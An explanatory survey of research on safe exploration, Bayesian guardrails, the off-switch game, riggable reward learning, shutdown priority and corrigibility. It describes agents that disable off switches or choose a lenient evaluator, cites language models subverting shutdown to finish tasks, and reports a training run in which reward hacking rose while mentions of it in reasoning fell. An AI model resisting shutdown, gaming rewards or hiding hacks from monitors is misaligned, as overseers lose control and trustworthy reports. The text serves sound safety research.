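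The new analysis also improves the rate at which questions become less frequent. For the catastrophe problem, making them ten times less frequent now takes a run $10^4$ times longer in one dimension and $10^{22}$ times longer in ten.

Vanessa Kosoy had already proved a Bayesian result of this kind in 2019, for finitely many states and hypotheses. Kosoy's agent can approach the best possible reward even with a mediocre mentor, as long as the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. The non-Bayesian agent is guaranteed only to approach its mentor's performance, but it can handle situations that never repeat exactly.

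### Abstaining when there is nobody to ask

A mentor may be too slow or expensive to consult, leaving the agent to act alone. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that can either commit to an existing policy or abstain. Abstaining always earns zero, while committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent knows one familiar input where committing is beneficial, and the reward for committing changes at a limited rate as inputs move away from it. This agent faces the same choice as a cautious Bayesian agent with no mentor, although it is not Bayesian either.

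One theorem shows that an algorithm that always commits on its first step can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar inputs are common enough. Many standard bandit algorithms commit on the first step because they begin by trying every action once. A second theorem shows that no algorithm can achieve sublinear regret if every input is extremely unfamiliar, because a single commitment could then lose as much as the agent would forgo by abstaining throughout the run.

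Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm draws a trusted region around the familiar input and makes it larger for longer runs. It abstains outside the region and commits inside it unless its data already show that committing is harmful. Regret grows more slowly than the number of steps if inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, though the bound worsens exponentially with the number of input dimensions.

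The agent still learns by making mistakes, but the trusted region limits how bad they can be. This works if danger rises gradually as situations become less familiar, but would fail if a severe hazard lay just outside the familiar ones. Abstaining must also be safe. For example, a hospital robot that stops whenever it is unsure could block a fire exit.

### The most alarming theory that is still plausible

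Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) return to Bayesian beliefs in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* and use them in a *guardrail*, a check that blocks dangerous actions before the agent takes them. The guardrail needs an upper limit on the probability of harm under the true theory of the world, even though the true theory is unknown.

Suppose three theories remain after some data:

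| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Second | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.0018 |
| Third | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.0060 |

The average probability of harm is the sum of the products, 0.0087. A guardrail that compared this average with a limit of 0.01 would allow the action, even though harm is more likely than not if the third theory is true.

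Bengio and colleagues instead use the highest probability of harm among the theories that are still plausible. They rank the theories by posterior probability and keep each one that has at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and all the likelier ones. The second theory's fraction is 0.09/0.99, so it stays if $\alpha$ is at most about 0.091. The third theory's fraction is 0.01/1, so it stays only if $\alpha$ is at most 0.01. With $\alpha=0.05$, the first two theories stay and the highest probability of harm is 0.02. With $\alpha=0.005$, all three stay and it is 0.6.

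#### How small the fraction must be

If $\alpha<\delta P^*$, where $P^*$ is the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the cautious figure is at least the true probability of harm at every step and for every action. The proof, like Cohen and Hutter's, uses the fact that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior of the true theory never falls below $\delta P^*$. Since $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta P^*$, the true theory then always stays on the list.

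For a 95% guarantee when the true theory had a prior probability of 0.1, $\alpha$ must be below 0.005. The guardrail would then keep the third theory and report 0.6. It could safely drop that theory only if the true one had a prior probability above 0.2. With thousands of theories, few will have priors near 0.2, so a guardrail with a real guarantee has to include some very improbable theories.

If the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the guardrail can use a simpler rule. It picks the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and probability of harm, and uses that theory's probability of harm. In the example, this is again 0.6. The rule is valid once there are enough data, but the theorem does not give the number needed. Also, an agent that changes its behaviour as it learns does not produce independent draws from a fixed distribution.

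#### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on an agent with ten actions and up to 25 steps per episode. Rewards depended on a hidden pattern of ten bits, and all 1,024 patterns were equally likely at the start. To imitate a conflict between profit and safety, a reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the episode.

With $\alpha$ near 1, the guardrail blocked few actions and the agent often died. With $\alpha$ near 0, it blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. At values in between, it did sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than a guardrail that used the average probability of harm. A 95% guarantee would require $\alpha$ below 0.00005, so the settings that were useful in this test did not have that guarantee.

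Even a guardrail given the true pattern allowed many deaths when its risk limit was 0.1 per action. A risk of 0.1 at each of 25 steps compounds to a 93% chance of death.

### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

All these Bayesian guarantees assume that the agent gave the true environment some prior probability. Suppose the hospital robot keeps its original two slip rates, 0.2 and 0.02, and its prior of 0.1 for the slippery floor, but the floor is worn and its true slip rate is 0.06. After 200 trips with 12 slips, the robot assigns a probability of 99.9997% to the floor being dry, and more trips at this slip rate would raise that probability further. Unless $\alpha$ is below about 0.000003, the cautious guardrail drops the slippery floor from consideration and gives a slip rate of 0.02, a third of the true rate.

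Bengio and colleagues note that under misspecification, when none of the candidate theories is exactly true, the belief for independent data settles on whichever theories are closest to the truth in relative entropy, a measure of how well they predict the data overall. A theory can predict ordinary trips very well and still be badly wrong about the rare event that matters.

Better incentives may not correct the behaviour of an agent whose model of its feedback is wrong. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) analyses such an agent choosing between honesty and sycophancy. Honesty is the only stable outcome when feedback clearly rewards honesty and clearly penalises sycophancy, but making honesty the more rewarding of the two is not enough to ensure this.

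Nearly correct modelling assumptions help less when mistakes cannot be undone. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves a regret bound with an extra term proportional to $T\zeta^2$, where $T$ is the number of episodes and $\zeta$ is the size of the model's error. A small constant loss per episode may be tolerable, but a small constant chance of catastrophe adds up, as it did over the robot's 1,000 trips. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that algorithms may produce bad policies without warning when such assumptions fail.

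#### Possible replies

One reply is to include so many hypotheses that the truth must be among them. Cohen and Hutter suggest the set of all computable world-models, and Ebtekar and Cohen's safety theorem uses such a set. Each hypothesis then gets a tiny prior probability. If the true environment takes 100 bits to describe, its prior is about $2^{-100}$, and the guardrail would need $\alpha$ below $10^{-31}$. With $\alpha$ that small, the guardrail would have to keep almost any alarming theory that the data had not refuted outright.

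Another reply is to choose hypotheses that overstate the danger. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) points out that an agent with a wrong model stays safe if the model is pessimistic enough about safety. If the robot's designers had set the slip rate on a dry floor at 0.07 instead of 0.02, they would still have been wrong about the worn floor, but the guardrail would not have understated the danger. The weak prior in the bridge experiment kept its agent away from the edge in the same way. However, designers can only do this for dangers they have thought of, which is the problem Cohen and Hutter set out to avoid.

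A third approach avoids assigning precise probabilities where there are no grounds for them. The agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) can hold a set of hypotheses without weighting them against each other, and it picks the action with the best worst-case expected value over the set. If the robot allowed for any slip rate from 0.02 to 0.2, fast driving would earn nothing per slot in the worst case, so the robot would drive slowly at first. When observations rule out some possible futures, the agent records the value of those futures so that its later choices stay consistent with its original plan.

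The agent had lower worst-case regret than classical learners in an environment with this kind of uncertainty. So far it handles only problems in which the state does not change. Its guarantee also covers only what is in the set, although a range of slip rates is easier to justify than two exact values.

The non-Bayesian results face the same difficulty. The algorithms of Plaut and colleagues need no prior over worlds, but they must be given a class of policies that contains the mentor's and a measure of distance that reflects real differences in danger. If a robot's sensors cannot distinguish a wet floor from a dry one, it will treat both as equally familiar and will not ask the mentor for help.

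#### What the computation would take

Cohen and Hutter's approximate algorithm for their agent goes through every possible history up to its planning horizon. With a discount of 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.01, that horizon is 459 steps. If each step had only 50 possible outcomes, there would be about $10^{780}$ histories. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent is not computable, though they hope that neural networks could approximate it.

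The first algorithm by Plaut and colleagues avoids posteriors, but the problem remains hard because the algorithm keeps a weight for every policy in a finite approximation of the policy class. For a million steps, one input dimension and a VC dimension of 10, their bound on the size of that approximation is about $10^{56}$ policies.

Bengio and colleagues propose training neural networks to estimate the posterior and to search for alarming theories. These networks would be fast enough to use while the agent is running, but the proofs do not cover the errors they would make. A wider safety margin might be enough to handle random errors, but an agent trained to get its actions approved could learn to find cases where the network underestimates harm.

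## When the learner can influence its own correction

Most of the methods for learning a reward from people treat a correction as evidence that arrives regardless of what the agent does. But a nurse can override the hospital robot only if she is nearby and its radio link works, and both may depend on the robot's route. A capable planner could score better by avoiding a correction or choosing who gives it. Whether it does this depends on how the designers connect people's input to its objective.

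### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied a simple case. A robot is considering an action whose value to a person is $U$. The person knows $U$ and the robot does not, but the robot's goal is to maximise the person's utility. It moves first and has three options:

- *Act* without waiting for the person, for instance by disabling the off switch. This yields $U$.
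- *Switch itself off*, which yields 0.
- *Defer*, by announcing the action and waiting. The person either allows it, which yields $U$, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

A rational person allows the action only when $U$ is not negative, so deferring is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$. The robot's incentive to defer is the difference between this and its next best option:

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]-\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$$

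This incentive is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of $U$. The earlier risky action gains 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 50 otherwise, so the incentive is 5, which equals the value of a perfect answer. The robot therefore has good reason to leave the switch alone, even though it is 90% sure the action is good.

The argument requires the person's choice to depend on $U$. If lightning might trip the switch at random, the robot learns nothing about $U$ by waiting to see whether it does, so one of its other two options is always at least as good as waiting.

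### How much error the robot will tolerate

People sometimes press the switch by mistake or fail to press it when they should. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow for any belief and any pattern of human error, and show that five numbers settle the robot's choice. Let $p$ be the probability that the action is good, $G$ the average gain if it is, and $L$ the average loss if it is not. Let $q_g$ be the chance that the person allows a good action and $q_b$ the chance that the person stops a bad one. Deferring is better than acting when

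$$(1-p)\,q_b\,L\;>\;p\,(1-q_g)\,G$$

The left side is the expected loss the person prevents, and the right side is the expected gain the person gives up. Deferring must also be better than switching off, which requires $p\,q_g\,G>(1-p)(1-q_b)L$.

The table applies this to the risky action, with a gain of 10 and a loss of 50. The last column assumes the person is equally accurate about good and bad actions.

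| Probability that the action is good | Gain from deferring to a perfect judge | Accuracy the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 64.3% |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 95.2% |
| 0.999 | 0.05 | 99.5% |

The two kinds of human error affect the robot's choice differently. At $p=0.9$, the robot should defer to a supervisor who allows every good action and stops only one bad action in ten. It should bypass a supervisor who stops every bad action but also 60% of the good ones, because deferring is then worth 3.6 and acting is worth 4. A hospital worried about irreversible accidents might want the second supervisor.

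#### Learning from the person first

Wängberg and colleagues model human error as a person sometimes trying to minimise their own utility. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, find this counterintuitive and also object that the robot never learns what the person wants. In their version, the person first sends the robot a set of choices between options. The robot uses these choices to form a belief about the person's utility, then acts, does nothing or defers to the person. The person perceives each option's value with random noise, so they mostly confuse options of similar value.

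Suppose the robot expects its action to improve on doing nothing by $\mu>0$, with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the person's error in comparing the two, and let $S=\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$. With $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ for the density and distribution function of the standard normal, as before, the gain from deferring instead of acting is

$$\Delta=\frac{\sigma^2}{S}\,\varphi\Big(\frac{\mu}{S}\Big)-\mu\,\Phi\Big(-\frac{\mu}{S}\Big)$$

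Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had derived the same two-part structure for a slightly different kind of noise. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the person overruled it equally often but at random. The first is the benefit of being overruled by someone whose choices respond to what is at stake. For an expected improvement of 1, the formula gives:

| Robot's uncertainty $\sigma$ | Person never errs | Noise $\tau=1$ | Noise $\tau=3$ |
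|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.08 | −0.02 | −0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | −0.13 | −0.34 |

The robot defers when it expects deferring to yield more utility than its best alternative. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a robot uncertain of the person's utility always defers to a person who never errs. They also prove that if the robot is certain of that utility, deferring to such a person only ties with its best alternative, and deferring to a fallible person is never optimal. If communicating with the person reduces utility at all, the certain robot never defers to anyone.

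Benavoli and colleagues also simulated 1,000 utility functions, with 30 noisy preferences from each. A robot that kept only its best estimate of the utility never deferred. Robots that kept an approximate posterior sometimes did, and the choice of approximation made little difference. The authors treat every failure to defer as disabling the switch. That is a strong reading, because a robot that acts without asking might still stop when somebody presses the button.

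### When the agent has learned enough

The main objection to relying on uncertainty is that learning removes it. A robot that is 99.999% sure its action is good should defer only to somebody who is right more than 99.995% of the time, and no such person exists. Little is lost if the robot's confidence is justified. But confidence can also come from a bad model of people, and then the robot stops deferring when it most needs correction. The nurse drove slowly because of a speed limit that the robot's model left out, and after ten trips the robot was almost certain of a weight of 5.

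The robot may be able to learn without the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the switch is the only source of information in their game. If other sources are available, the robot might disable the switch, consult them and then decide. Suppose a nurse judges the risky action with 90% accuracy, and the robot could judge it with 95% accuracy by studying old records. Deferring to the nurse is worth 7.6, while disabling the switch and reading the records is worth 8.3.

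Designers could make the robot less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this strengthens the robot's incentive to defer but makes it less useful, and that the loss of usefulness is larger when the robot has more actions to choose from. More deference isn't always safer. In their example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off.

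### Steering the evidence

In the off-switch game, the robot can block the person's judgement but cannot change what the person wants. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, considered an agent that learns its reward while optimising for it, so its actions affect which reward it learns. They describe the learning process as a rule $\rho(R\,|\,h)$, which gives the probability of each candidate reward $R$ after a complete history $h$ of actions and observations. The agent tries to score well by whatever reward the rule gives it.

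#### Choosing whom to ask

Suppose the hospital robot is on a slippery floor and must learn how much weight to give near-collisions. Its designers have it adopt the weight named by the first person it asks. The robot already knows that the logistics manager will say 1 and the nurse will say 5. With a weight of 1 it can drive fast and earn 0.80 per slot, while with a weight of 5 it has to drive slowly and earns 0.60, so it asks the manager. If the hospital intended a weight of 5, the resulting fast driving is worth nothing.

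The same rule can make the robot choose an option that is worse under every candidate reward. On a dry floor, fast driving is best under either weight and earns 0.98 per slot with a weight of 1 and 0.90 with a weight of 5. Suppose the manager's office is far enough away that going there reduces earnings by 0.05 per slot. The robot still goes, because 0.98 less 0.05 is 0.93, which is more than 0.90. The trip only gets it an easier standard, and asking the nurse would have led to better results under both weights.

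Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's policy can change the expected probability of some reward. Here the probability that the weight is 1 is 100% if the robot asks the manager and 0% if it asks the nurse. A process is *unriggable* if, from any point onwards, every policy leads to the same expected probabilities.

*Uninfluenceable* is a stricter requirement. It means that the reward depends on facts about the environment $\mu$, which the agent's actions can reveal but not alter:

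$$\rho(R\,|\,h)=\sum_\mu P(R\,|\,\mu)\,P(\mu\,|\,h)$$

The posteriors over reward weights used for demonstrations and written rewards have this form if the intended weight is a fixed fact. A robot that reasons this way gains nothing from asking the manager, because the manager says 1 whatever the hospital intends. The answer is equally likely under both weights, so it doesn't change the robot's belief.

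#### What the theorems establish

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because a Bayesian agent cannot expect its own belief to move in a particular direction. The average of $P(\mu\,|\,h)$ over the histories that a policy might produce equals the prior $P(\mu)$, so the expected probability of $R$ is $\sum_\mu P(R\,|\,\mu)P(\mu)$ for every policy.

Designers can use this to check an update rule. Suppose the rule treats the manager as 80% reliable, while the robot's model of the world predicts that the manager will say 1. If the robot starts with equal probabilities, it can foresee that asking will raise the probability of a weight of 1 from 0.5 to 0.8. The rule is riggable, even though it looks Bayesian, because its assumption about the manager conflicts with the robot's own model.

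An unriggable process also rules out choices like the trip to the manager's office on the dry floor. If one plan is certain to score worse than another under every candidate reward, and both plans lead to the same expected probabilities of those rewards, the first plan must score worse overall.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that unriggable processes are also uninfluenceable if the set of possible environments is rich enough. In a small set, a process can be unriggable but still influenceable. Suppose the robot must ask either the manager or the nurse for the weight before its first trip, while it still thinks that a slippery floor and a dry one are equally likely. The manager says 1 if the floor is slippery and 5 if it is dry, and the nurse says the opposite. The chance of a weight of 1 is 50% whoever the robot asks, so the process is unriggable. But the robot can still choose its objective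 to suit its circumstances. Asking the manager leads to the lenient weight on the floor where it helps most, for an average of 0.85 per slot, compared with 0.79 for asking the nurse.

A target that the robot cannot influence may still be wrong. If designers define the intended weight as whatever the manager would have said, the robot cannot change that weight, but it may be the wrong one. The same is true of rules that use what people would have said if the robot had stayed parked. Such rules remove the benefit of manipulation, but the robot then needs a good model of a conversation that never took place.

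### Removing the reason to interfere

Designers can also change how the agent scores a plan in which its reward changes. Suppose the robot is on a slippery floor with ten slots left and a weight of 1, and a nurse is about to change the weight to 5. The table shows how several designs would score allowing the change and blocking it.

| How the robot scores its plan | Change goes ahead | Robot blocks it |
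|---|---|---|
| By whichever weight it has at the time | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| By its current weight, expecting to drive slowly after the change | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| By whichever weight it has, plus compensation | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| By its current weight, ignoring the change | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| By its belief about the intended weight | 7.0 | 6.0 |

The last row describes a robot that thinks weights of 1 and 5 are equally likely and does not know which the nurse will choose. This is the only design in the table that gives the robot a positive reason to let her speak, but that reason fades as the robot becomes certain.

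#### Compensation

*Indifference* methods make the agent's score the same whether or not people change its reward. One way is to add to the score, at the moment of the change, the value the agent expected under the old reward minus the value it expects under the new one. Here that adds $8.0-6.0=2.0$. The robot then gains nothing by blocking the nurse or persuading her to make the change.

An indifferent robot has no reason to protect the means of correction. If a route with no radio reception earned 0.01 more reward, the robot would take it, and the nurse could no longer reach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note a related limit of Soares and colleagues' earlier method, which could at best make a robot indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

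The compensating reward also has to be accurate. If the robot's estimates put it off by 0.5, the robot gains by provoking changes when the reward is too high and by preventing them when it is too low. Even with the right compensating reward, the robot will not prepare for its new objective. It might run down its battery just before a change that calls for a long trip, because the compensating reward makes up for the lower reward it can then expect under the new objective.

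#### Judging by the current reward

A *current-reward* agent judges future outcomes by the reward it has now. It has no incentive to adopt a more lenient weight just to raise its score, because it still scores the plan with its current weight. But it can still have a reason to resist a change. If the robot predicts that a weight of 5 will make it drive slowly, it expects a loss of 2.0 under its current reward.

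Designers can remove that reason by making the agent plan as if it would follow its current reward for ever. This needs no compensating reward, but the agent then plans with a false prediction of its own behaviour. The robot might start moving a row of beds and leave them blocking the corridor when the nurse changes its task. It also has no incentive to ask about its reward. The false prediction may be hard to maintain if the agent learns from experience, because its records would show that its behaviour changes after a nurse intervenes. If the planner started using that information, the robot would again have a reason to resist.

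#### Putting shutdown first

A later paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), proposes giving a shutdown instruction strict priority over the task, so that no amount of task reward could make up for disobeying it. The learner must prefer shutting down when told to shut down and staying on when told not to. The paper cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which several language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

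Strict priority for obeying shutdown instructions is difficult to combine with uncertainty. If nearly every action slightly changes the chance that the robot will obey a future shutdown instruction, those small changes decide what the robot does and the task hardly matters. Designers would have to specify which effects count. They would also have to make the robot recognise a genuine instruction, because the priority does not help if the robot misreads one.

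### Redirecting a confident assistant

A robot that never blocks correction can still be impossible to redirect if it misreads what people do. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) show this in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, where a person and a robot build a shape from blocks. Two blocks remain. The person places one, and then the robot places the other. The target shape needs either both blocks at the side or one at the side and one on top, and only the person knows which.

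Suppose the person wants both blocks at the side and places the first one there. A robot that uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person is simply doing the task. Someone with this target would always start at the side, while someone with the other target would do so half the time. If the robot's prior probability for the correct target was $b$, its posterior is

$$\frac{b}{b+\tfrac12(1-b)}=\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

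With $b=0.2$, this is only 0.33, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. Placing the first block on top would not help the person, because that rules out the correct shape. Whenever $b$ is below one third, no move by the person leads to the right result, however rational the robot assumes the person to be.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot assumes that people choose actions partly for what the actions communicate. A person who wanted one block on top and one at the side would start on top, because even an ordinary robot would then put the next one at the side. Starting at the side therefore signals the other target. If the person is perfectly rational, the robot becomes certain of the correct target after one move, even if it initially gave that target a probability of 0.01.

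They prove that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal strategy for both players when each possible goal has its own signal and the person loses nothing by signalling. Computing it takes time proportional to the number of goals times the number of human and robot actions. The proof also assumes that the true goal is on the robot's list, both players know the prior, and the person is perfectly rational. They checked the results numerically on the two-shape example, without human participants.

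The assumption about people matters most. If a person wants one block in each place but starts at the side without thinking about what that signals, the robot becomes certain of the wrong target. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the robot still responds more to people's actions than an ordinary robot does, which gives people more control over the outcome. That seems right for users who learn how the robot interprets their actions. In this setting, though, "corrigible" means only that the person can redirect the robot by signalling a goal. The result does not cover a robot that could prevent the person from moving.

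### Training that hid the evidence

Designers can damage the evidence themselves by training directly on a model's written reasoning, which is one of the things Google monitors to detect misbehaviour. To estimate the effect of such training, Google looked for signs of reward hacking in an existing small run that was not part of any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

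During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the reasoning might therefore have concluded that hacking was becoming rarer. In a comparable run without visible reasoning, hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the direct pressure on the reasoning caused the fall in hacking-related words.

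At the start, about 89 of every 100 hacks were mentioned in the reasoning. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, in line with the features of the solutions, there would be 126 by the end, with about 80 mentioned in the reasoning. A monitor that counted only the mentioned hacks would show a 10% fall.

The training also made the absence of any mention of hacking weaker evidence that a solution was not a hack. Suppose 10% of solutions were hacks at the start, and that the reasoning never mentions hacking when there is none. A solution whose reasoning didn't mention hacking then had a 1.2% chance of being a hack. By the end, with 12.6% of solutions being hacks, the chance would be 5.0%. A monitor that kept using the old likelihoods would be overconfident, like a change detector whose assumed override rates no longer hold.

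The run shows that training can weaken the link between a model's behaviour and the evidence people use to judge it. These figures do not show that the model intended to hide anything, because training that penalises certain words in the reasoning will favour outputs without those words even if the model has no plan to deceive.

Google's stated policy is to avoid training directly against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on the report, thezvi argues that indirect pressure may still be making written reasoning harder to monitor. Developers therefore need evidence from the model's solutions even if they put no direct pressure on its reasoning. In this run, the rise in hacking showed up in the solutions.
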